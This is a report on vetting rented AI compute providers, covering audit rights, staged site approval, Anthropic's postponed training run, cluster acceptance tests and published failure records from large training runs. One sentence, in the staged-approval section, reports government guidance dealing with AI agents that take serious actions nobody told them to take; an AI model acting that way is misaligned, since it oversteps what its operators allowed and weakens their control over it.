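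The European standards body ETSI has completed a security baseline for platforms that host AI training and inference, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026). The baseline covers the platform's security functions, components, interfaces and services, both in data centres and in small "edge" installations near users, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

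A customer can already require TS 104 033 in a contract, but ETSI does not certify products, so the contract also has to specify who will test the platform, at which site, and what happens if it fails. The specification is a baseline that suits edge installations as well as data centres, so it is probably best treated as a minimum for a frontier training run. The customer would still need separate evidence about the landlord's staff and building.

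### The right to inspect

A developer that finds the documents not detailed enough can negotiate audit rights, which are contract terms that let it or its chosen auditor inspect the provider. A right to receive "relevant reports" once a year may produce only another copy of the SOC 2 report. A stronger clause names the buildings and systems in scope, lets the developer inspect at short notice after an incident, gives it original logs, and sets a deadline for fixing whatever the auditor finds. The clause should also require the provider to obtain the same rights from its landlord and subcontractors, since a contract with the provider doesn't automatically let the developer enter someone else's building.

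Providers can reasonably reply that one customer's inspection can expose another customer's secrets. An inspector may see whose equipment is in which hall, how large a rival's cluster is or how a shared network separates its users, and raw logs may mix the activity of several customers. Inspections also bring more people near the machines, which is a security risk. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" between users with private data, model owners with valuable weights, and operators who must guard against hostile tenants.

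The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial law that has applied since January 2025, offers a compromise. It requires banks' contracts for critical computing services to include rights of access, inspection and audit, but lets the parties agree on another form of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers. For example, an auditor could sign confidentiality agreements with everyone involved and report only on the controls that protect the client, or several customers could hire one auditor together. AI developers could copy either arrangement.

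The confidentiality objection to customer inspections is weakest for the largest training runs, because a customer that rents a whole building doesn't share it with other tenants. The provider may still run that building from a management plane that serves its other sites, so an independent auditor would need to inspect that part. A customer could also inspect a new building before any other tenant moves in.

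Many contracts may lack even a basic duty to report incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people from government, industry and academia, identified a need for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. A developer should ask the provider to report any suspected intrusion into its management plane, even before anyone knows whether it reached the developer's machines.

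A public auditor would help with a different problem, that outsiders cannot see private reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes US legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. A federal agency or a licensed private organisation would do the auditing. Auditors would stage simulated cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its weights, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). This goes well beyond SOC 2, where an auditor can confirm that a procedure exists without trying to defeat it.

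The argument for outside auditors is that a developer has commercial reasons to describe its own security favourably. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits but doubts that they would be effective. A company could probably satisfy the letter of a risk report if it wanted to, and someone would still have to decide what the report must contain and whether it was good enough. He also writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Compute providers raise a similar objection to being inspected themselves.

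If a developer rents its clusters, its auditor would also have to enter the provider's premises. Simulated attacks on the developer's own network would not cover the provider's administrators, who may have more access than any of the developer's staff. Unless a law gave the auditor the right to enter, the developer would have to negotiate it in advance.

### Approving a site in stages

In staged certification, a customer first approves a site for work that would do little damage if something went wrong, then allows more sensitive work as evidence accumulates. No public standard requires this for compute providers.

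Several existing practices resemble staged approval, but none sets out a series of approvals for a rented site. The US military has long issued interim authorizations that let a system run for a limited time, under stated conditions, before it receives full approval. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency), sets out ten voluntary practices for developers. They deal mainly with AI agents that take serious actions nobody told them to take. The advice includes using independent external auditors, carrying out a structured risk assessment before each training run, and starting only when the developer's leaders are satisfied, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Amodei would require a risk assessment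 at the start of training. WilmerHale organises its security advice for builders by project stage, starting with the location and the investors.

The illustrative scheme below combines these ideas with the threats described earlier. No named company is known to use it in this form.

| Stage | Evidence required | Who signs | What reopens the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Paper review | Audit reports for this address and its landlord; network diagrams; lists of owners and subcontractors; draft audit rights | Developer's head of security and senior lawyer | A new owner, landlord or subcontractor; an expired report |
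| 2. Site inspection | Building and cables compared with the drawings; entry logs; firmware checks on a sample of machines | Independent assessor for the findings; head of security for the decision | Building work; a break-in; any move of the management systems |
| 3. Low-sensitivity work | Acceptance-test results; several weeks of complete logs from work on public models and data | Provider's site manager; developer's head of infrastructure | Unexplained access; missing logs; data that survives deletion |
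| 4. Small training jobs | Checkpoints saved, restored and deleted with the real keys; a working limit on outgoing data; an incident drill | Developer's heads of security and training | A major firmware update; a new tenant on shared equipment; a new link between buildings |
| 5. Full run | Every earlier problem fixed, or accepted in writing; monitoring staff on duty; a tested way to stop the run | Developer's chief executive or a board committee, with the assessor's report attached | A serious incident; a larger cluster; a more capable model than the approval assumed |

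The document review should come before the contract is signed, while the developer can still withdraw or ask for design changes. The inspection checks whether the documents match the building. An inspector might find an outgoing cable that is missing from the diagrams, or a contractor's office inside a restricted area.

For low-sensitivity work, the developer can run a model whose weights are already public, so a thief would gain nothing. It can also leave a decoy file named after a valuable checkpoint and see whether anyone opens it. The small training jobs are the first to put secrets at risk, because training code can reveal the methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want developers to protect. To reduce that risk, the developer can use an older version of the code that omits recent discoveries, which would still test most of the same systems.

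Different people should sign for the security findings and for the decision to accept the remaining risk, as in FedRAMP, where an assessor reports the findings and an official accepts the risk. Someone who has promised investors a new model by spring is badly placed to judge whether the security controls work. That person may still be entitled to accept a known weakness, provided the written record shows who decided and what they knew.

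A trigger need not restart the whole approval. New firmware might mean repeating the small jobs, while a change of owner would reopen the paper review. The threat can also change while the site stays the same. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, as WilmerHale recounts. Any customer with a long contract in the region then had reason to review an assessment made in peacetime.

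Delay is the main cost. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost $7.2 million a day, so leaving them idle during a six-week approval would cost about $300 million. A developer can avoid most of that by reviewing documents and inspecting the building during construction, approving each hall as it opens, and using the low-sensitivity stage for work it needed to do anyway.

Approval in stages is better at catching carelessness than malice. A provider that loses logs during a trial would probably lose them during the main run, but a patient spy would behave well until the valuable model arrived. A small trial job may also never use the part of the network that contains a backdoor. A good record in the early stages therefore cannot replace technical limits on what the provider's staff can do.

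### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, partly on security grounds. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models, and Amodei wrote on 30 November that the decision was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. The company wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment with human values. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's leaders announced a similar step the same day for their next flagship model.

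Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters and begun to require their use for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety projects, and is moving more than 100 others. It is also replacing outside software with its own code, which should reduce the number of suppliers an attacker could exploit. The press accounts do not say who hosts the restricted clusters, or whether a weakness at any provider contributed to the delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model.

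Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. Mathur reports that Amodei called the scale typical of what AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were turning up across the industry. If so, compute providers that have never run such a search probably have a comparable backlog. Anthropic advertises SOC 2 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate, so a company can evidently have both and still have thousands of unfixed problems. A vetter could ask a provider when it last searched its own systems this way and how many serious findings are still unfixed.

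The January date is conditional. Amodei wrote that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic separately decided to pause the release of a model because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Johnson's article describes the training delay as a release pause, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two. Only the training delay resembles a stage in the approval of a cluster, and Anthropic both sets the standard for passing it and judges the result.

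Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, objects on this basis that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. There is some evidence that the delay happened. In its S-1, the stock-market prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to strengthen protection against theft of its weights. Tech Trenches accepts this as a sign that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before it publicly presented it as a safety measure.

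Outside evaluators could check some of Anthropic's account. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as organisations now working inside Anthropic with employee-like access. The public may not learn what they see. METR, which measures AI capabilities, spent August to October there studying how much AI was speeding up research, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The study did not test how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

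The compute provider could also use the billing records and technical data that Heim and colleagues describe to confirm to an auditor, in confidence, roughly when tens of thousands of chips began to work on one job. The auditor would need an agreed definition of when pretraining starts, because Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during the delay. The provider has records of the start date that Anthropic did not write, but it could not confirm that the security work was finished.

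## Functional tests before a cluster is accepted

A cluster must pass acceptance tests before the developer takes it over. These include burn-in, in which new machines run at full load for hours or days so that weak parts fail before training starts. Unlike an audit report, the results describe the machines the developer will train on. A sensible contract starts the rent only after the cluster passes. Some providers charge for GPU time before the cluster is finished. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists this among the failings that can put a provider in the lowest category.

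### From one server to the whole cluster

Testers begin with single servers, because a bad part is much easier to find there than in a job that spans thousands of machines. Chip makers publish checklists for these tests. The table follows AMD's checklist for servers with eight MI355X chips.

| Test | Faults it can find | Time | AMD's pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory and firmware | Missing chips, mixed versions, badly seated cables | Minutes | Eight GPUs, each at full link speed and width; 3 terabytes of system memory; the latest firmware on every server |
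| Arithmetic under load | Chips that are slow or that crash when hot | 1 hour, then 3 to 10 hours of a combined test | No failures |
| GPU memory | Cells that lose or change data | 8 hours | No memory errors in four rounds |
| Links inside the server | Slow or broken connections between chips | 2 to 11 minutes | Bus bandwidth (explained below) of at least 304 gigabytes a second |
| Network between servers | Bad cables, network cards and switches | 2 hours of link tests, 10 hours of group operations | Expected bandwidth on every server |
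| Training job | Faults that appear only when everything runs at once | 24 hours | The job finishes without a failure |

The inventory catches many faults. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* (2024) describes how the small AI developer set up 4,088 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs in 511 servers. About 10% of the servers failed to boot, mostly because of physical faults such as miswired cables, broken power supplies and missing internal wires. Others booted with some internal connections running at a quarter of their proper width. Technicians had to reseat cables in about a quarter of the servers, probably because the cables sat where any GPU repair could knock them loose.

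The vetter's inventory should also record how many spare memory rows each GPU has used, because a GPU could pass a memory test with few left. In NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU, the hardware replaces failing rows with spares without notifying the software. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studied such repairs at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Real workloads ran too slowly on 5.6% of the servers with 1 to 10 repaired errors and on 83.3% of those with more than 10.

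To test arithmetic, each chip multiplies large matrices and has to reach a target speed. AMD's *System Validation* adds a test that holds every chip at a set power for a sustained period while a monitor counts how often temperature, clock speed or power leaves its permitted range. The memory tests write patterns, such as a single 1 moving through zeros, and read them back. A pass can mean little if the threshold is low. For example, when AMD first checks the links between pairs of chips, any speed above zero passes, and only a later benchmark sets a minimum. A vetter should therefore ask for every server's measured speeds and look for the slowest.

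### All-reduce and bus bandwidth

Network tests rely heavily on all-reduce, an operation that adds up the results from all chips and gives each chip the total. If three chips hold the numbers 1, 2 and 5, all three hold 8 afterwards. In training, the numbers are the proposed changes to the weights, and there can be billions of them.

Testers report the speed of an all-reduce as its bus bandwidth. For S bytes, t seconds and n chips:

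bus bandwidth = (S/t) × 2(n − 1)/n

The second factor counts the data each chip sends. In one common method, the n chips form a ring and each cuts its data into n pieces of S/n bytes. Each chip passes n − 1 pieces to its neighbour while the totals build up, and another n − 1 while the finished totals travel round the ring. It therefore sends 2(n − 1)S/n bytes in t seconds. The NVIDIA forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* explains that this rate is meant to be compared with the speed the hardware can achieve. S/t is unsuitable for that comparison because it depends on how many chips take part.

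In a sample result in AMD's *RCCL Benchmarking*, eight chips sum 8.59 gigabytes in 0.0409 seconds, or 210 gigabytes a second. Multiplying by the factor of 1.75 gives a bus bandwidth of about 367 gigabytes a second. The guide sets the pass mark for the MI355X at 350, while AMD's acceptance checklist for the same chip sets it at 304, so a server that reached 320 would meet the checklist's threshold but not the guide's. The contract should therefore state the required bus bandwidth, the amount of data and the number of chips.

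Testing the network across racks is hard because there are so many possible routes. A ring of n servers can be arranged in n! orders, which use different links, so no tester can try them all. Xiong and colleagues instead test pairs of network cards on a round-robin schedule. With N cards, N/2 pairs run at once, and every card is paired with every other in N − 1 rounds. For 1,000 servers with eight cards each, that takes 7,999 rounds, or about 22 hours at an assumed ten seconds per round. Their quick version pairs each card with one partner at each distance (under the same switch, one level up, and so on) and needs only three rounds in a three-level network. It tests every card but only a tiny share of the routes.

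Imbue's network had problems that no test of single servers could have found. A faulty design for its top level had produced eight separate networks with no path between them. After the rewiring, almost every switch port reported excessive heat, in some cases above 70°C, even though no data was flowing yet, because gaps between the switches were letting hot air back to the front. Many links then failed only when they carried traffic. An ordinary all-reduce would not have loaded all of them, because the software keeps some of the traffic inside each server, so Imbue wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. Most ports carried over 97% of their theoretical capacity, but some switches crashed temporarily. Imbue disabled or repaired every port that failed.

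Networks can route around broken links, which makes them robust but hides how many links are broken. Imbue found that rerouting became unreliable once about 10% of the network had problems. In Azure's A100 clusters, Xiong and colleagues found that speed held up only while at least half of the spare links worked. A network can therefore reach full speed during the test with little reserve left. The pass mark should include a maximum number of dead links as well as a minimum speed.

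### Storage, power and cooling

AMD's general acceptance guide lists ten storage benchmarks, to be run three times each, but its overview gives no pass marks. A developer can work out its own pass marks from the size of its checkpoints. Suppose a checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes, plausible for a model with a trillion weights. At 200 gigabytes a second, the cluster writes it in a minute. If the chips wait during the write and the run saves after every half-hour of training, saving takes up about 3% of the time. At 20 gigabytes a second, the write takes ten minutes, or a quarter of the time. Many training systems reduce this delay by writing in the background, but the storage still has to finish one checkpoint before the next is due.

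Read speed matters most after a crash, when every server loads the checkpoint at once. Imbue's servers shared an outside connection of about 10 gigabits a second, so a 12-terabyte checkpoint would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to arrive. Imbue solved this by keeping three copies of each file inside the cluster. A storage test should therefore include a restart in which all the servers load a checkpoint together, timed from the crash to the first new training step.

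Power and cooling need to be tested with all the machines in the hall running, since a machine may run well only while its neighbours are idle. Some of Imbue's servers had voltage problems only when their GPUs, network cards, processors, memory and disks all ran at their limits, which typically happened only in real training. An overheating GPU slows down to prevent damage, and one slow GPU delays all the others. Xiong and colleagues note that manufacturers fit every GPU with the same cooling, although some positions in a rack are warmer than others. They also found 35 times as many faulty network links in tropical data centres as in those at higher latitudes.

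To pass, a cluster should keep every chip at its normal speed while the building draws the full contracted power. A cluster that passes in cold weather may fail in hot weather, so a developer that takes over a site in winter could require the provider to repeat the test during the first hot spell.

### A training job with a known result

The last test is a real training job, small enough to finish in a day or so, which the developer has already run on a cluster it trusts. The developer compares the speed and the loss with those of the earlier run.

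Testers usually express speed as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the useful arithmetic the cluster performs divided by what its hardware could perform at its peak. Training a standard model takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 405 billion weights needs about 2.4 trillion operations per token. If 1,024 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, together process 170,000 tokens a second, their MFU is 40%. The other 60% is lost to communication, waiting for data, and calculations that run below the peak rate. A chip's peak is higher for less precise number formats, so MFU figures are comparable only if they use the same format.

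Unexpected patterns in model FLOPs utilization (MFU) help identify the fault. Imbue recorded the MFU of every step because an average would have hidden these patterns.

| MFU compared with the expected level | Cause that Imbue usually found |
| --- | --- |
| Under a tenth from the start | A dead switch high in the network, or a bad connection between a GPU and its network card |
| 30% from the start | One server with the wrong settings for direct transfers between GPUs and the network |
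| 60 to 80% from the start | Weak network links, or a processor that had slowed itself down |
| Good at first, then dips to 70% every 15 seconds | Overheating or a failing power supply |
| Slow decline that a restart cures | Software on different servers pausing at different times to clear its memory |

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and it falls along a fairly predictable curve during training. With the same code, data order and random seed, the curve on the new cluster should nearly match the curve from the old cluster. The curves will differ slightly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The developer can run the reference job several times and require the new curve to stay within the spread of those runs. A curve outside that spread suggests wrong arithmetic, damaged data or a wrong setting, even if the job ran quickly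 and reported no errors.

AMD requires only that the training job finish, so a cluster that ran at half speed or trained a poor model could pass. Nanos and colleagues are stricter and want providers to run multi-server jobs whose results match reference numbers. AMD suggests using up to 128 servers (1,024 GPUs) for the large training job, which would test only about 1% of a 100,000-GPU cluster. A short job can also miss silent data corruption if the faulty chip makes an error only once in several weeks.

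### What Microsoft's tests caught

SuperBench, built by Xiong and colleagues, tests new Azure clusters before Microsoft opens them to customers. It runs 24 benchmarks, ranging from tests of single components to short training jobs, first on individual servers and then on groups. Because nobody knows in advance how fast a healthy server should run each benchmark, SuperBench works out a typical result from all the servers and flags any that fall too far short of it. It compares the whole spread of speeds during a test, so a server that is fast on average but occasionally stalls can still fail.

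Xiong and colleagues tested more than 3,000 servers with over 24,000 A100 GPUs over 90 days and found 10.36% of the servers defective. A test in which each network card sends data to itself caught 6.04% of all servers. Copying data between the main processor and the GPUs caught 2.03%, training BERT, an old language model, caught 1.59%, and matrix arithmetic caught 0.23%. These figures overlap because some servers failed several tests. A vetter who tested only matrix arithmetic would have missed about 98% of the defective servers.

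Some faults don't appear when each part is tested alone. On certain A100 servers, Xiong and colleagues found GPUs that could compute or communicate at full speed but slowed down when they did both at once, because the two kinds of traffic interfered in the chip's cache. In a separate sample of slow servers, 21.5% were slow on only one of six common workloads. A developer should therefore include its own training code among the tests.

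Comparing servers with each other cannot reveal a fault they all share, such as a wrong setting in the standard installation. Catching such a fault requires fixed targets. There was also no independent check of which servers were bad, since "defective" meant that a server had failed a test. Still, Microsoft had little commercial reason to exaggerate the share of its new servers that were faulty.

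The best-known result from SuperBench is weaker because it comes from a simulation. SuperBench reports that testing lengthened the average time between incidents on a server from 11.6 to 262 hours, a factor of 22.61. The simulation assumed that the full set of tests finds every fault, and that a repair takes an hour with testing and a day and a half without. The paper's result on testing time may be more useful. Running every test before every job took 100 hours per server in a simulated month, and choosing tests according to each server's predicted risk cut that to 8 hours with slightly more incidents. A developer could use this approach for regular checks after the handover.

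### Breaking things on purpose

Machines will fail during a long run whatever the tests show, so the developer also needs to know how well the provider handles failures. The developer can check this by running drills, preferably unannounced, during a trial training job.

- **Remove a server.** Someone cuts the power to one machine. The provider should notice, alert the customer and bring in a working spare, all within agreed times.
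- **Cut a link.** Someone unplugs a cable between two switches. The job should continue at nearly the same speed over other routes, and the broken link should appear in the provider's monitoring.
- **Restart from a checkpoint.** The developer kills the whole job and starts it again on a partly different set of servers. The loss should continue along the old curve.

Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, give formulas for the cost of each failure. If a spare server is ready, the whole job loses the time it takes to notice the failure, plus on average half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time to restart. They assume that good providers notice within 15 minutes and restart a job in 10. With hourly checkpoints, a job on 4,096 GPUs then loses 55 minutes per failure, or about $15,000 at $4 per GPU-hour. For weaker providers they assume an hour to notice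 and 15 minutes to restart, which raises the cost to about $29,000. If the job also has to wait an hour for a replacement server, the cost rises to about $45,000. Drills before the cluster is accepted can measure the provider's actual times, which can then be used in place of these assumptions.

Spare servers are the easiest part for a provider to promise without having. Experienced providers told Nanos and colleagues that they keep 2 to 6% of their servers ready as replacements. Imbue wanted 10 to 20% more machines than a run needed, perhaps because its cluster was new and still unreliable. Whatever the number, a developer should ask to see the spares running and check that the provider has not promised the same ones to several customers.

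Nanos and colleagues ran a few drills on an Amazon cluster of four servers. A training job recovered in under two minutes with software that keeps spare copies of the model on other GPUs. The cluster's health checks found simulated hardware faults in under two minutes, and working servers replaced the faulty ones in under 20 minutes. These are good results, but a job on four servers has far fewer connections to rebuild than one on thousands.

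Drills also show whether anyone can find the faulty machine. A job often stops with no sign of which server caused the failure. When a job on 48 servers kept failing, Imbue would run six small jobs on eight servers each, then regroup the servers into eight jobs of six. If one job failed in each round, the server that had been in both was almost certainly faulty.

### Ratings and NVIDIA's badge

A developer that lacks the time or access to test many providers can start from published results. ClusterMAX 2.0 rated 84 providers in November 2025 on ten criteria, including security, storage, networking and reliability, and sorted them into five grades. Only CoreWeave received the top grade, Platinum. Lambda, which supplies Anthropic's site in Texas, received the third-highest, Silver. The grades are relative to other providers, so a Gold grade does not guarantee a particular speed or failure rate.

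Nanos and colleagues tested each service for about five days and admit that they "can't measure reliability at scale over time". Their interviews with more than 140 customers partly make up for this. Providers received the criteria in August 2025, several weeks before testing closed, and some rushed to prepare. A few first installed Slurm, a standard job scheduler, about a week before handing over a cluster. SemiAnalysis penalised long delays and tried to separate what customers already used from what the provider had just put together. Even so, the test cluster was probably better than what an ordinary customer would have received that month.

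In their 2026 article, Nanos and colleagues estimate that a job on 4,096 GPUs would lose about 6% of its computing budget to failures at a Gold provider and 21% at a Silver one. Based on their tests and interviews, they assume one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours at the Gold provider and one per 15,000 at the Silver one. They also assume that the Gold customer uses better recovery software, so the gap would shrink if both customers used the same software.

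SemiAnalysis sells market data, including rental prices, to companies and investors with a stake in these rankings. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) state in the first edition, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, that no client's payments depend on the ratings. Large customers evidently take the ratings seriously, since SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes* carries praise from infrastructure executives at OpenAI and Meta. Highly rated providers also use the ratings in advertising, as CoreWeave does in *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*. None of this shows that the ratings are biased, but a developer should use them to draw up a shortlist.

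NVIDIA launched its own scheme, Exemplar Cloud, in May 2025. Providers run a fixed set of training jobs and compare the results with NVIDIA's reference system. *Nscale achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud status on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes the test from the provider's side. Nscale ran 14 jobs on 512 GPUs each and sent the logs to NVIDIA. NVIDIA asks for three sets of runs and judges the fastest, so a cluster that fell short half the time would still pass 87.5% of the time. Nscale's result doesn't depend on choosing the fastest set, because it ran the set eight times across all 64 racks of the installation and all 112 runs passed.

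That is good evidence about a hall in Iceland but much weaker evidence about the site in West Virginia that Nscale is to build for Anthropic, although it shows that Nscale's engineers can bring a cluster of that type up to standard. NVIDIA's published scaling results also stop at 2,048 GPUs, and networks often develop new problems as they grow.

NVIDIA has a conflict of interest as an examiner because it sells the chips and, at Anthropic's Texas site, also invests in the cloud provider. It says the scheme should help "drive consumption" and strengthen its relationships with cloud providers. It also helps providers earn the status, which gives it a reason to fix slow clusters, to customers' benefit, but little reason to publish a list of those that failed. However, the benchmarks are public, and Oracle notes that customers can rerun them on its machines. A result that the developer has reproduced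 on its own cluster is better evidence than the status.

### What three days without a failure prove

If a provider runs 1,000 servers at full load for 72 hours and none fails, the test covers 72,000 server-hours without a failure. If every server has the same constant failure rate, r per hour, and failures are independent, the probability of this result is e^(−72,000r). That probability drops to 5% when 72,000r is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on r is about one failure per 24,000 server-hours.

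At that rate, a cluster of 12,500 servers (100,000 GPUs at eight per server) would still have a failure every 1.9 hours, or more than 1,100 in a 90-day run. The real rate could be much lower, but this test is too small to show it. The same method gives a bound if some servers do fail.

| Failures in the test | Best estimate for 12,500 servers | 95% bound for 12,500 servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None possible | One every 1.9 hours |
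| 3 | One every 1.9 hours | One every 45 minutes |
| 13 | One every 27 minutes | One every 17 minutes |

Testing the whole cluster is much more informative. If all 12,500 servers ran for 72 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the cluster's failure rate would be one failure a day.

If 1,000 servers run for 72 hours without a failure, the vetter should ask why. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of the machines in a new cluster break every week, which implies 13 failures in such a test. The rate that Nanos and colleagues assume for good providers implies 23, and the one that Salpekar and colleagues expect at Meta implies about 19. A provider that reports none may have excellent machines, but it may also have picked its best 1,000 servers, or replaced the ones that broke and restarted the test. Burn-in is meant to get weak servers replaced, but a clean run after replacements is little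 evidence of how the rest will behave. The developer should choose the servers itself, or test all of them, and should ask for the logs of every attempt.

The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful. New hardware often fails more in its first weeks, in which case an early test overstates the later rate, whereas wear in old hardware makes a test understate it. Xiong and colleagues found that the average time to the next incident fell from 719 hours after a server's first incident to 152 hours after its twentieth. Part of that fall reflects selection rather than ageing, because only bad servers reach a twentieth incident. This fits Imbue's experience that a small group of machines broke repeatedly until someone repaired them properly. Failures are also not independent, because a broken cooling pump or switch can stop hundreds of servers together. The bound is therefore a rough guide,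 and the count of failures has to continue during the run.

A clean test shows that these machines, with this firmware and under this load, ran at the required speed for three days. It rules out gross defects, and if 1,000 servers pass, those machines are very unlikely to have a failure rate like the one Salpekar and colleagues expect. This is well worth knowing because most clusters have early faults.

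A good test result is not evidence that the people who run the cluster are honest. An administrator who intends to copy the weights has no reason to slow the cluster down. A cluster can also perform well when its provider is careless about security. Nanos and colleagues found providers patching critical vulnerabilities that they had learned of only when SemiAnalysis contacted them. A dishonest provider could change the firmware the day after the test, or edit the logs it hands over. The developer can make results harder to fake by running the tests from its own software and repeating them without notice, but these precautions protect only the measurements.

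## What the records of real training runs show about clusters

Acceptance tests last days, while a training run can last months. Records from clusters already in use show how reliable machines are over that time. A few developers have published such records, and a vetter can ask a provider for its own records.

### From OPT-175B to Llama 3

Meta trained OPT-175B, an early open language model, in 2021 and 2022 and released the engineers' logbook with the model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures over two months led to at least 35 manual restarts and the removal of more than 100 servers. The run used 992 GPUs, which would fill 124 servers at eight each, so the engineers removed almost as many servers as the run needed at any one time. The paper also estimates that the job restarted automatically more than 70 times, which brings the average to about one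 restart every 14 hours.

An average like this hides periods of frequent interruption. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions of the OPT run in one two-week period. Some restarts had causes other than hardware faults. When the loss rose sharply, Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

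The most widely quoted record is from Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. The unexpected ones came every 3.1 hours on average.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share of 419 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
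| Other GPU parts (on-chip memory, system processor, heat sensors) | 42 | 10.0% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.2% |

The paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but its counts add up to 419, and the 148 for faulty GPUs are 35.3% of that. The same error affects the total for all GPU faults, given as 58.7%, which should be 64%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) wrongly cites this run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs.

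The Llama 3 run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times. The OPT run had needed at least 35 manual restarts on a sixteenth as many GPUs. Automation probably explains most of the difference, so a vetter should ask how many failures there were and how much training time was lost to each one.

### Failure rates since 2025

Clusters of different sizes are easier to compare by the number of chip-hours per interruption. The table below gives this figure for the two older runs and for later records from three sources. Wan and colleagues describe two runs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Salpekar and colleagues give figures for a recurring job at Meta, and *SIGMA* (2025) covers a cluster of "early-life" accelerators, meaning AI chips that had recently entered service.

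| Cluster | Chips | Interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New accelerators, first months | Over 1,600 | 5.52 a day | About 7,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 105 in two months | About 14,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | About 51,000 |
| ByteDance, second run | 9,600 | 94 in one month | About 74,000 |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | About 83,000 |
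| ByteDance, first run | 9,600 | 155 in three months | About 134,000 |

These figures cover different kinds of interruption. The OPT figure covers only hardware, while the ByteDance figures include faulty code but leave out planned changes. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. Even so, interruptions per chip were about seven times as frequent on the new accelerators as in the Llama 3 run.

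The causes also change as engineers fix old problems. In Meta's recurring job, faulty GPU computation fell from the leading cause of interruptions to the fourth, at 7.4%, and GPU memory became the leading cause, at 22.9%. Another 18% came from devices attached to the servers, partly because a firmware bug had locked solid-state drives in read-only mode. A provider's record from two years ago may therefore include problems that have since been fixed and leave out newer ones.

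Extrapolating from a smaller cluster's record to a larger one is also risky. At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues expect an interruption every 18 minutes. Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. Just setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

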